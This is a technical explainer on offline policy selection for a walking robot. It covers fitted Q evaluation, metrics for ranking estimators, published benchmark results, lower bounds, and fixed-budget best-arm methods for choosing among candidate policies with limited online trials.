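The lab should set data aside before it trains any policy, and it should split by whole episodes because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Deciding how much to set aside is hard. Held-out data removes the bias that comes from judging a policy on the transitions it was trained on, but FQE needs a lot of data. Zhang and Jiang used a million transitions for FQE on Atari games, where BVFT worked with 50,000. With a log of a million steps, a reasonable compromise is to train the policies and fit FQE on 900,000 and keep 100,000 for choosing among the FQE runs. Because FQE then reuses the policies' training data, its estimates will tend to be somewhat high. If the lab has already trained its 16 policies on the whole log, it must either retrain them or choose among them using data they were trained on.

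The lab should next choose the discount factor γ, because FQE estimates the discounted return for whatever γ it uses. If the lab cares about total reward, and so prefers the steady walker in the earlier example to the sprinter, it should use a γ much closer to 1 and run more rounds of FQE.

Then the lab runs FQE on every candidate, with several settings and several seeds per setting. With four settings and three seeds, 16 candidates require 192 fits and 160 checkpoints would require 1,920, so it makes sense to thin out the checkpoints first. The lab uses LSTD-Tournament or its successor to pick the setting for each candidate, then averages over that setting's seeds. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* similarly averages over three separately initialised FQE models per policy.

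The lab can check FQE in two ways without running any trials. It can train a policy to imitate the behaviour policy, run FQE on it and compare the estimate with the average discounted return in the log. If the two are far apart, the FQE settings are wrong for this robot. The lab can also compare FQE with a different kind of estimator. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports FQE alongside model rollouts, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. For 1,000-step walks, only the rollouts are likely to help, and if they disagree sharply with FQE about a candidate, the lab should not put much trust in either estimate.

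The ranking should include the uncertainty in each estimate, because that affects which candidates are worth testing. Suppose the estimates and their standard deviations are 62 ± 3 for candidate A, 60 ± 12 for B and 55 ± 2 for C, and the lab can test two of them. Ranking by a cautious lower bound, one standard deviation below the estimate, puts A first and C second. But if the errors are independent and roughly normal, B has a 44 per cent chance of being better than A and C has about a 3 per cent chance, so B should get the second test. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) found in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* that ranking by lower bounds doesn't always reduce the regret of a shortlist. They repeatedly sample a plausible value for every policy and choose the ranking that does best on average by the team's chosen measure.

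The spread across seeds and settings covers only the randomness of fitting. All 12 fits for a candidate extrapolate from the same gaps in the log, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. The lab should therefore also record the average distance between each candidate's actions and the logged actions in the same states. A high estimate with a narrow spread deserves much less trust if that distance is large.

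## Checking how far the offline ranking can be trusted

The lab now has an FQE estimate for each of its 16 policies. Before it uses the resulting ranking to drop any of them, it needs to know how often such rankings are right. Researchers can check this in simulation, where they can run every policy as often as they like and compare the estimates with the true values.

### Three ways to score an estimator

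Most studies use the same three measures. Absolute error is the distance between a candidate's estimated and true values, usually averaged over the pool. Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, replaces both sets of values with ranks and correlates the ranks. It is 1 when the estimates put the candidates in the right order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. Top-k regret is the value a lab gives up by keeping only the *k* candidates with the highest estimates:

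$$\text{Regret@}k = \max_{i} V_i - \max_{j \,\in\, \text{top-}k} V_j .$$

With *k* = 1, this is the selection regret of a lab that deploys the top-ranked candidate without testing it. The table compares three invented estimators on the same five candidates.

| | True value | Inflated estimator | Close estimator | Outlier estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 80 | 300 | 66 | 78 |
| Candidate B | 70 | 280 | 68 | 71 |
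| Candidate C | 60 | 270 | 72 | 58 |
| Candidate D | 40 | 240 | 44 | 41 |
| Candidate E | 20 | 210 | 18 | 95 |
| Mean absolute error | | 206 | 6.8 | 16.2 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Regret@1 | | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Regret@2 | | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The Inflated estimator scores every candidate about 200 points too high but still ranks them perfectly. The Close estimator is off by less than 7 points on average, but it ranks C ahead of A, which leads to a regret of 20 points, only 6 less than the average for a random pick. The Outlier estimator is nearly exact on four candidates but greatly overestimates the worst one and ranks it first. A shortlist of its top two still has no regret.

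Accurate estimates guarantee a good pick if they are accurate for every candidate. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) shows that if no estimate is off by more than *e*, selection regret is at most 2*e*. The best candidate's estimate is at most *e* below its true value, the chosen candidate's estimate is at least as high, and the chosen candidate's true value is at most *e* below its estimate. The largest error in the pool sets this limit. It is 28 for the Close estimator and 150 for the Outlier estimator, which is more than the whole range of values.

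A good ranking can show the lab which policy to prefer, but absolute error matters when the lab has to decide whether even the best one is good enough to install. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise distinguishes ranking measures, which suit selection, from estimates of a policy's absolute value, which a team needs to judge the cost and danger of a deployment.

Published regrets are hard to compare because papers scale them differently. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates, whereas *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) divides it by the best candidate's value. The Close estimator's regret of 20 is 0.33 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second. Top-k regret is also calculated as if the team could then identify the best of the *k* without error, so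 a lab has to add the errors of its own trials.

### Early results on ranking with FQE

Paine and colleagues ran a large early test of FQE as a way to choose among trained policies, using ten simulated tasks that ranged from simple control problems to a humanoid that sees through its own camera. On each task they trained 256 policies with three algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the log. Critic regularised regression (CRR) also imitates logged actions but gives more weight to those with high critic values, much as AWAC does. D4PG, an algorithm designed for online learning, pushes the policy toward the action with the highest critic value, with no penalty for choosing actions outside the log. To get the true values, they ran every policy for 100 episodes, or 25,600 episodes per task, which is 80 times the lab's budget.

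The critics learned in training overestimated the policies' values on every task. In the worst cases, the humanoid tasks, D4PG looked like the best algorithm but was the worst. Re-evaluating each policy with FQE greatly reduced the overestimation. Within the cloning and CRR policies, the FQE ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks, and the regret of a shortlist of five was often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, FQE still overestimated D4PG, and the correlation stayed low both within the D4PG policies and across the mixed pool.

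The lab's pool also mixes algorithms. AWAC and IQL copy logged actions, as CRR does. ReBRAC and Cal-QL optimise against a critic under a penalty, so they fall somewhere between CRR and D4PG. If overestimation differs by algorithm in the same way here, the lab can trust the order among its AWAC policies more than a comparison between an AWAC policy and a ReBRAC one.

The same experiments help decide between the two scores that d3rlpy computes. The average value at the starting states ranked policies better on nearly all tasks than the score based on successful episodes, even with the success threshold that worked best. The average TD error ranked policies poorly.

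*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a common test for the field. It pairs two public collections of logs, D4RL and RL Unplugged, with ready-made policies, including snapshots saved at exponentially growing intervals during training. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) reports that FQE gave the most consistent results on DOPE, while the results of learned models and importance sampling varied with the task. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still uses DOPE's measures to compare its learned simulator with FQE and four other estimators from the benchmark.

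Tang and Wiens studied a medical setting, where nobody can try dozens of untested treatment policies on patients. They used a simulator of sepsis with eight treatments, at most 20 steps per patient, and a reward of +1 for survival or −1 for death. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 episodes of random treatment and ranked them on another 10,000. They repeated the whole experiment ten times.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values |
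|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |

The learned model behaved rather like the Inflated estimator, but erred in the opposite direction. It scored almost every policy close to 0 and still ranked them tolerably. The doubly robust estimate, which is preferred in theory, sometimes led to a regret above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a shortlist of five, every estimator had a regret near zero.

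Tang and Wiens used importance sampling to cut the 96 policies to 24, then ran FQE on those alone. This matched or beat FQE on the full pool with about a quarter of the fitting, except when the ranking data shrank to about 500 episodes. A lab with 160 checkpoints could do the same, although on 1,000-step walks it would have to replace importance sampling with rollouts in a learned model.

These correlations probably overstate FQE's ability to rank policies, because the pools were so varied. Tang and Wiens's pool included policies after a single training iteration, and DOPE includes early snapshots. Suppose FQE's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points in any pool. If the true values have a standard deviation of 30, the estimates correlate with them at 30/√(30² + 10²), or about 0.95. If the lab has 16 finished policies whose values have a standard deviation of 5, the same errors give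 a correlation of 0.45. A wrong pick loses less value there, but a benchmark correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence that FQE will order the lab's own candidates correctly.

### Atari, where no method reliably beat a random pick

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues tested selection on two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. They drew a million logged transitions from different stages of another agent's training. Half went to training policies with conservative Q-learning (CQL), and the other half to ranking them. The candidates differed only in the strength of CQL's penalty and the number of training steps. (The paper gives 90 as the number of policies in its plot of the results, though the grid in its appendix produces 60.)

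FQE's estimates had little relation to the true scores and changed with the sample of the log it used. The researchers then split each game's policies into an early-training pool and a late-training pool, and compared FQE and IBES, the Bellman-error method, with a random pick. Neither method consistently beat the random pick across five samples of ranking data. In the early Breakout pool, IBES tended to choose critics with few training steps because their values, and therefore their Bellman errors, were still small.

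CQL is a conservative algorithm, so staying close to the data does not by itself make policies easy to rank. Liu and colleagues suspect that poor data coverage made ranking difficult. The logs were not collected with these candidates in mind and may not have included what some of them would do.

A separate experiment was designed to have good coverage. It used 90 CQL policies trained on Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), with and without random repetition of the agent's last action. With about 1,000 episodes of ranking data, FQE had low regret in most cases. When it failed, it had usually overestimated one candidate by a wide margin, as the Outlier estimator does. IBES failed when the critic with the smallest Bellman error was still far from optimal. The most dependable method used FQE to choose ten of the 90 policies and then IBES to choose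 one of those ten.

This success is weaker evidence for the lab than it seems, because the researchers collected the ranking data by running a mixture of all the candidates and, in one version, a near-optimal policy. The lab would need three times its whole budget to collect 1,000 such episodes, and it could then average each candidate's returns directly. The Atari experiment used a log that somebody else produced, which is much closer to the lab's position.

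### Why no selection method can work everywhere

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing a policy is as hard as evaluating one, because a reliable selection method could be used to evaluate a policy. Choosing looks easier because the lab needs only the order of the candidates, and the Inflated estimator gets that order right even though its values are badly wrong.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, and a selection method always picks a policy within 4 points of the best candidate. We can use this method to evaluate a policy π by adding a new first step to the environment, where one action ends the episode with a payoff *r* and the other starts the original task. The method then chooses between a policy that takes the payoff, whose value is *r* by construction, and a policy that enters the task and follows π. The log needs no new data from the original task, only made-up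 transitions for the new first step.

1. Set *r* = 50. If the method picks π, then π is worth at least 46, because the method is never more than 4 points short.
2. Set *r* = 75. If the method picks the payoff, π is worth at most 79.
3. Keep halving the interval, with *r* = 62.5 next, and so on.

After five choices the interval is about 3 points wide, and its midpoint is within 6 points of π's true value, allowing for the method's 4-point tolerance. If a selection method needed much less data than evaluation does, we could use it to evaluate policies with less data too, which is impossible where evaluation inherently needs a lot of data.

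It can be extremely hard. Consider a chain of *H* states with *A* actions in each. One action leads on and the rest end the episode with nothing, and only the last state pays. If the action that leads on is always the one the behaviour policy takes least often, the log almost never reaches the end, and nothing else in it reveals the payoff. From this construction, Liu and colleagues derive that any reliable selection method needs at least on the order of

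$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best candidate. With eight actions and 20 steps, the numerator alone is about 10¹⁷.

The sepsis simulator also has eight actions and 20 steps, and Tang and Wiens got a rank correlation of 0.89 there from 10,000 episodes. The simulator has only 1,440 states, many treatment sequences lead to the same states, and random treatment covered them widely. Yin and colleagues show that, when the number of states is finite, the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy grows roughly as *H*³/(*d*ε²), where *d* is the probability that the behaviour policy reaches the rarest reachable state-action pair at a given step. In the chain, *d* is exponentially small, so the two results agree.

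The theorem also allows for pools in which selecting a policy is easy even though evaluating the candidates is hard. If all the candidates have the same value, any choice is optimal, however badly the lab estimates that value. If one candidate is far better than the rest, rough estimates are enough to identify it.

The exponential bound does not apply to direct trials. In the chain, the candidate that always takes the right action reaches the last state every time. The hard case in the proof is telling whether the payoff there comes half the time or slightly less often. If the alternative is 30 per cent, about 65 trials of the candidate give the right answer about 95 per cent of the time, however long the chain is. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) proves a stronger result. Some problems require a log of exponential size even if it comes from the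 best fixed plan for collecting data and gives exact rewards and transitions. A learner that can choose its next action after seeing the last result solves the same problems easily. A few trials can therefore be more useful to the lab than a much longer log.

### Tuning with no trials at all

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and try to make the offline ranking good enough to replace online tuning. Their method, TOReL, trains an ensemble of models of the environment on the log. It chooses the models' settings to minimise the sum of the ensemble's prediction error and the disagreement among its members, while keeping the two about equal. If the error were much larger than the disagreement, the models would be agreeing on wrong predictions. TOReL then runs each candidate policy in the models and ranks the policies by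 median return.

TOReL's scores had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where standard estimators were also run, TOReL achieved such a correlation on six, FQE on four, importance sampling and doubly robust estimation on one each, and a method that learns weights for state-action pairs on none. The roughly 2,000 experiments were too many to repeat, so the small difference between six and four may be partly due to random seeds. The other methods, however, had the advantage of settings from the DOPE paper, which Fellows and colleagues describe as tuned online.

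They also measured how much interaction an online tuner would need to match TOReL's choice of settings for ReBRAC. The tuner, from Jackson and colleagues, gives more trials to settings that might still prove best. It needed 16,000 samples on a simulated cheetah, 36,000 on a hopper, and 7,700 and 5,000 on two tasks with a robot hand. On a two-legged walker it did not match TOReL's choice within the budget. If a sample is one control step, the largest of these figures, 36,000, amounts to 36 full-length trials, about a ninth of the lab's 320. On four of the five tasks, then, a good offline ranking saved a useful but modest number of trials. The lab has enough trials to check such a ranking rather than rely on it.

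### Shortlists that contain a dangerous policy

Top-k regret depends only on the best policy in a shortlist. Suppose the older controller on the lab's robot has a value of 40, and two estimators each propose three policies. The true values are 70, 65 and 60 in one shortlist and 70, 65 and 5 in the other. Regret@3 is the same for both, but testing the second shortlist means running a policy that is much worse than the older controller and falls almost at once.

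*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) borrows a measure from finance to capture this. It treats the shortlist as a portfolio and computes

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best value in the top } k \;-\; \text{value of the behaviour policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the values in the top } k}.$$

The safe shortlist has a ratio of 30/4.1, or about 7.3, and the other has a ratio of 30/29.5, or about 1.0. Plotting the ratio for several values of *k* shows how an estimator's risk changes with the number of policies a team can test.

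The ratio penalises spread above the average as much as spread below it, so a shortlist worth 50, 48 and 46 scores 6.1, while one worth 70, 40 and 40 scores 2.1 even though its best policy is 20 points better. With *k* = 1 the spread is zero and the ratio is undefined. Yang and colleagues also mention replacing each policy's average return with the average of its worst outcomes and computing top-*k* precision or regret from that. For the lab, where a fall uses up one trial and does no other harm, plain top-*k* regret is the better guide. A team whose robot breaks when it falls should also look at the risk.

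### Warning signs the lab can check

All these measures require the true values, so the lab cannot compute them for its own pool before it runs any trials. It can still look for signs that the ranking is wrong.

The quickest check is whether each estimate is possible. If the robot can earn at most 3 points a step and γ is 0.99, no policy has a discounted value above 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so an estimate of 340 must be wrong. Liu and colleagues treat any estimate more than 100 points above the maximum as a sign that FQE diverged, and they never pick that policy. This is sensible when the ranking alone decides which policy to deploy, but a diverged estimate is not evidence that a policy is bad, so a lab that can run trials can give it one or two. Tang and Wiens instead cap FQE's targets at the largest possible return. With a cap, the sign to look for is a cluster of candidates whose estimates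 are at the cap.

An estimate can also be implausible without being impossible. If the best logged episode has a discounted return of 180 and FQE gives a candidate 280, the candidate may have combined good pieces of different episodes, or FQE may be extrapolating. The candidate's distance from the logged actions helps to tell these apart. Even a perfect imitation of a noisy controller won't match its actions exactly, so the lab can use a cloned policy's distance as a baseline. If the clone's torques differ from the logged ones by 0.2 on average, a candidate at 0.25 is close to the data and one at 0.9 is far from it. The lab can also plot the estimates against the distances for all 16 candidates. If the estimates rise steadily with distance, the ranking may reflect overestimation more than quality. The distance covers only the states in the log, though, so a candidate can stay close to the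 logged actions there and still drift into new states over a long walk.

Disagreement between FQE runs also helps show how far to trust the ranking, especially when the runs use different halves of the log, since the Atari results depended so much on the sample. If two runs have independent errors and their estimates correlate at *r*, each run's correlation with the true values is about √*r*. For example, if the runs correlate at 0.5, each correlates with the true values at about 0.7. Errors common to both runs raise *r* without making either more accurate, so √*r* is best treated as an upper bound.

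The range of returns across a learned ensemble of models is another signal. Fellows and colleagues found that this range was wide when data were scarce, and on the simulated hopper it stayed wide as the log grew. If a candidate's predicted return runs from 50 to 250 depending on the model, the lab should treat its place in the ranking as unknown.

### Why a shortlist is safer than a single pick

Overestimation is one of the main reasons a candidate ranks first, so picking only the top-ranked candidate is risky. A shortlist only has to include a good candidate, because a few trials will expose an overestimated one. Suppose the best of 16 candidates is worth 10 points more than the other 15, which are all equal, and FQE's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best candidate then ranks first 26 per cent of the time and in the top five 68 per cent of the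 time. If one bad policy also has a hugely inflated estimate, picking the top-ranked candidate fails every time, while a shortlist of five loses one place.

Testing five candidates 20 times each takes 100 of the lab's 320 trials, while testing all 16 that often would take the whole budget. FQE seems to compare policies from the same algorithm better than policies from different ones, so the lab could test the top candidate from each of its four algorithms. The fifth could be the candidate with the widest uncertainty among those that might still be best.

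Trials cannot find a good policy that the shortlist left out. If the ranking carried no information, a shortlist of five from 16 candidates would include the best one only 31 per cent of the time. When the runs disagree and the policies that differ most from the logged behaviour have the highest estimates, the lab should lengthen the shortlist or give every candidate a few trials.

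## Testing candidates online with few episodes

A shortlist reduces the number of policies the lab has to run on the robot, but the lab still has to choose among them using noisy trials. It needs to know how many trials a comparison takes and how to divide the trials among the policies.

### How many trials separate two policies

Suppose two policies have values of 80 and 70, and the return of a single trial has a standard deviation of 30. Occasional falls can easily cause this much noise. A walker that collects 95 in four trials out of five, and 20 when it falls, has a mean return of 80 and a standard deviation of 30.

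If the lab runs each policy *n* times, the difference between the two averages is centred on the true gap Δ, with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). Averages over a few dozen trials are close to normal, so the probability that the better policy has the higher average is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For P = 0.95 the bracket must equal 1.645, which gives

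$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{1.645\times 30}{10}\right)^2 \approx 49 .$$

The number of trials needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap in performance between two policies. A gap of 20 points requires 13 trials of each policy, and a gap of 5 points requires 195. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) extends this rule from two options to many.

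Testing each of the 16 candidates 49 times would take 784 trials, about two and a half times the lab's budget of 320. With 20 trials each, the lab would have an 85 per cent chance of correctly ordering a given pair of candidates that are 10 points apart.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the best candidate has to beat 15 rivals at once. If it is 10 points better than 15 equal policies, it ranks first 42 per cent of the time with 20 trials per policy and 70 per cent with 49. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 120 trials per policy, or roughly 1,900 in all.

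Missing the best candidate often loses little performance, though. In that pool, giving each candidate 20 trials results in an average selection regret of about 6 points. If the leader were only 2 points ahead of a rival, identifying the better one with 95 per cent probability would take more than 1,200 trials of each, and the lab would gain at most 2 points. It should use its trials to find large differences instead.

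All of this assumes independent trials. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. If the lab runs policy A all morning and policy B all afternoon, the effect of a motor warming up during the day will look like a difference between the policies. Running the candidates in a shuffled order, from the same range of starting positions, uses no extra episodes and removes most of the problem.

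### Sharing the trials among the candidates

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after a gambler who wants to find the best-paying machine in a row of slot machines ("arms"). In the fixed-confidence version, the experimenter sets the error rate in advance and tries to use as few trials as possible. The lab has the fixed-budget version, in which the number of trials is given and the aim is to minimize the chance of a wrong choice.

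Uniform allocation gives every candidate 20 trials. Its weakness is that it gives 15 more trials to a policy that fell over in each of its first five.

Successive rejects, which Audibert and colleagues proposed, follows a fixed schedule of phases and drops the worst candidate after each one until one candidate is left. With 16 candidates and 320 trials, it drops the first candidate after each has had 7 trials, drops the eighth after each remaining candidate has had 12, and gives the last two 53 each.

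Sequential halving (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013, *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*) splits the budget equally over log₂ K rounds, where K is the number of candidates, so 16 candidates take four rounds. In each round, the lab gives every remaining candidate the same number of trials, then drops the worse half.

| Round | Candidates left | New trials each | Trials each so far | Trials used in the round |
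|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 35 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 75 | 80 |

Each finalist gets 75 trials instead of 20. If the two finalists are 10 points apart, the lab ranks them correctly about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent under successive rejects and 85 per cent under uniform allocation.

The drawback of halving is that its early cuts rest on very little data. In the pool where one candidate is 10 points better than 15 equal ones, the best one has about a 24 per cent chance of being in the worse half after five trials each, in which case the lab never tests it again. Halving works best when many candidates are far behind, as in a pool where a dozen policies can barely walk, because five trials are enough to remove those.

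An offline shortlist would add little here. If the lab used FQE to drop eight candidates before the first trial, then by the same arithmetic, halving over the other eight would give each finalist about 92 trials instead of 75, but the lab would risk dropping the best policy without testing it. The first online round also removes eight candidates, and it uses 80 trials to compare them on real returns rather than FQE estimates.

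Giving every surviving candidate the same number of trials makes sense when their returns are equally noisy. But a policy that walks steadily might have returns with a standard deviation of 5, while a faster one that often falls might have 40. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) adapts sequential halving to this case by giving more trials to the candidates with noisier returns.

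The upper confidence bound (UCB) method has no rounds. After each trial the lab computes for every candidate

$$U_i = \text{average return of } i + c\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where *nᵢ* is the number of trials that candidate has had, and it tests the one with the highest *U*. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With σ = 30 and c = 2, a candidate averaging 70 over 20 trials has U = 83, and one averaging 62 over 4 trials has U = 92, so the lab tests the second. With c = 0.2 the values are 71 and 65, and the lab stays with the first.

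The right value of UCB's exploration constant *c* depends on the performance gaps between the candidates, which the lab doesn't yet know. If *c* is too small, one unlucky early trial can make the method stop testing a good policy. If it is too large, the method approaches uniform allocation. Sequential halving is easier to use for a fixed set of policies because it has nothing to tune. UCB is more attractive when the lab wants to use prior estimates, share information between similar policies through a Gaussian process, or handle policies that change as they are trained.

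### What the guarantees promise

Theorists measure the difficulty of a pool by *H*, the sum of 1/Δ² over every candidate except the best, where Δ is the difference in mean return between that candidate and the best. *H* is large when many candidates are nearly as good as the best. Audibert and colleagues proved that for both successive rejects and a UCB method with a large exploration bonus, the regret of the final choice falls exponentially as the budget grows, at the best possible rate up to a factor logarithmic in the number of candidates. Unlike their UCB method, successive rejects doesn't need a parameter that depends on *H*. Karnin and colleagues came closer to the theoretical limit, also without a parameter to tune.

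Nobody can remove the logarithm altogether. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, showed that for some pools any method's error probability is at least of the order of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{H\ln K}\right)$$

with *T* trials and *K* candidates, leaving out constants. A method that knew *H* exactly could do without the ln K, which is about 2.8 for 16 candidates. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) describes this as a key difference between the fixed-budget and fixed-confidence problems.

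These results say how quickly errors shrink, and they are nearly useless for predicting the error at 320 trials. Karnin and colleagues' bound on the error of sequential halving is

$$3\log_2 K \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{8 H_2 \log_2 K}\right),$$

where *H₂* is a close relative of *H* and returns lie between 0 and 1. For the pool with one leader 10 points ahead, noise of 30 points translates into *H₂* ≈ 576, and at *T* = 320 the formula gives an "error probability" of nearly 12. It drops below 5 per cent only at about 100,000 trials, yet plain uniform testing gets there with 1,900. A lab that wants to know how well a plan will work should simulate it on invented pools that resemble its own, which takes a few minutes.

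### The winning score is too high

Suppose all 16 policies are equally good, with a value of 60, and the lab tests each one ten times. Each average has a standard deviation of 30/√10 ≈ 9.5. The highest of 16 independent normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 77, an overestimate of 17 points known as the winner's curse. With 20 trials each, the overestimate is still 12 points.

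Sequential halving shrinks the excess, because a policy that got lucky early has to keep scoring well over many more trials. With the same 16 equal policies and 320 trials, the excess is roughly 5 points. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that the averages of the eliminated policies are biased downward, since a run of bad luck ends the testing before good luck can make up for it. The lab should therefore not treat the final averages as unbiased estimates, even for the eliminated policies.

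The upward bias in the top score does no harm when the lab only has to pick one of 16 equally tested policies, because the top scorer is still the best guess. It matters when the lab compares the winner with something else. If a policy with a true value of 60 scores 77, it looks like a clear improvement over an old controller with a carefully measured value of 65, but it is 5 points worse. If fine-tuning then raises the policy's value to 65, comparing its new score with the original 77 will make it seem to have lost 12 points.

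To remove the selection bias, the lab can run fresh trials of the chosen policy and average only those. Pooling them with the trials used for selection brings some of the bias back. For example, ten lucky selection trials averaging 77 and forty fresh ones averaging 60 give a pooled score of 63.4.

The lab could reserve trials for a confirmation run with little effect on the selection. If it ran sequential halving on 280 of its trials, with 4, 8, 17 and 35 trials per survivor in the four rounds, each finalist would get 64 trials instead of 75, and the chance of correctly ordering two finalists 10 points apart would fall from 98 to 97 per cent. After rounding, 54 trials would remain for the confirmation run, enough to measure the winner's value with a standard error of about 4 points. If the old controller's value is also uncertain, some of the 54 should go to measuring it.

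### How many policies are worth testing

A team can also ask how much it gains from putting one more policy on the robot. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, borrowed a tool from language research to answer this and called the result Expected Online Performance. It is the value a team can expect from the best of *b* policies when it picks the *b* at random from everything it trained. With *N* policies sorted from worst to best value $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$, the estimate is

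$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that policy *i* is the best of the *b* draws. Once a researcher has the values of all *N* policies, the formula gives the whole curve without further experiments.

In an invented example, a safe algorithm has four policies worth 60, 62, 64 and 66, and an erratic one has four worth 20, 50, 60 and 90. A team that can test only one policy should use the safe algorithm, which has an expected value of 63 against 55. If the team can test more policies, drawn at random with replacement, and deploy the best, the erratic algorithm is better. Its expected value is about 69 against 64 with two tests, and 80 against 65 with four.

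Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found this flip in published scores for a simulated hopper, which they used to compute the expected return of the best policy at each budget. The scores covered three settings of behavioural cloning and thirty of CQL. BREMEN trains its policy inside a learned model.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Best of 1 | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Final reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
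| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| Critic regularised regression | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

CQL is clearly the best choice in the last column, but cloning did slightly better when a team could deploy four policies or fewer. Critic regularised regression and BREMEN also change places at eight policies.

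Kurenkov and Kolesnikov trained policies for stock trading, building energy management and a simulated industrial plant, giving every algorithm an equal tuning budget. Behavioral cloning was often the better choice when few tests were available. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they estimated that a team would have to deploy about seven CQL policies to find one better than cloning.

They also used the curves to compare ways of choosing which policies to test. No method was best in every case. Picking at random was competitive with FQE, especially at small budgets, and picking the policies whose actions were closest to the logged ones did reasonably well on many of the energy and industrial datasets. This agrees with the mixed record of offline ranking on Atari and is a reason not to rely on FQE alone when choosing which policies to test.

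The simplest step for the lab is to add a cloned policy to the pool. The lab has to train one anyway to check FQE, and a clone rarely does much worse than the old controller.

The budget in these curves is the number of policies tested, and the method assumes that the team learns each policy's value almost exactly. In their own experiments, the researchers averaged 100 episodes per policy. At that rate, testing eight policies would take 800 trials, and the lab could test only three. It could test more by running fewer episodes per policy, but the scores would be noisier and it would sometimes pick the wrong policy. The curve does not include that loss. Like top-*k* regret, it also excludes the harm that bad policies may do during testing, a limit that Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge.

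### Distractor policies

Jackson and colleagues put the noise back in. Their protocol imitates a team that tunes an algorithm with real trials:

1. Train a set of policies with one algorithm, 20 in their experiments, drawing the settings at random from a range that stays the same for every dataset.
2. Run each policy for many episodes and store every return.
3. Draw 8 of the 20 policies and let a UCB method choose among them. Each pull of an arm reveals one stored return.
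4. After each pull, note which policy has the highest estimate and record its true average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh draws, 500 times in all, and average the results.

The output is a curve of the chosen policy's true value against the number of trials. Step 5 uses the stored returns, so it requires no new robot runs. The fixed range in step 1 prevents researchers from trying different settings on every dataset and presenting them as one method.

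Most of the curves rose with more trials, as expected, but some dipped first. Jackson and colleagues traced the dip to what they call distractor policies. Among the ReBRAC policies they trained on a simulated hopper, a cluster had mediocre average scores but higher best scores than policies with better averages. A team that has seen only one trial of each candidate will tend to prefer a policy that happened to score near its best.

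An invented pool of eight policies shows how strong the effect can be. Four steady policies always return 80, and four distractors return 95 or 40 with equal probability, for an average of 67.5. If the lab tries one random policy once and deploys it, it has a 50 per cent chance of deploying a steady one, and the expected return is 73.75. If it tries all eight once and deploys the top scorer, at least one distractor scores 95 with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94 per cent, so the lab almost always deploys a distractor. The seven extra trials therefore lower the expected return to about 68.

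Running more trials of each candidate reduces this problem. With 20 trials each, a distractor averages above 80 only if it scores 95 at least 15 times, which happens 2 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the four distractors averages above 80 is about 8 per cent.

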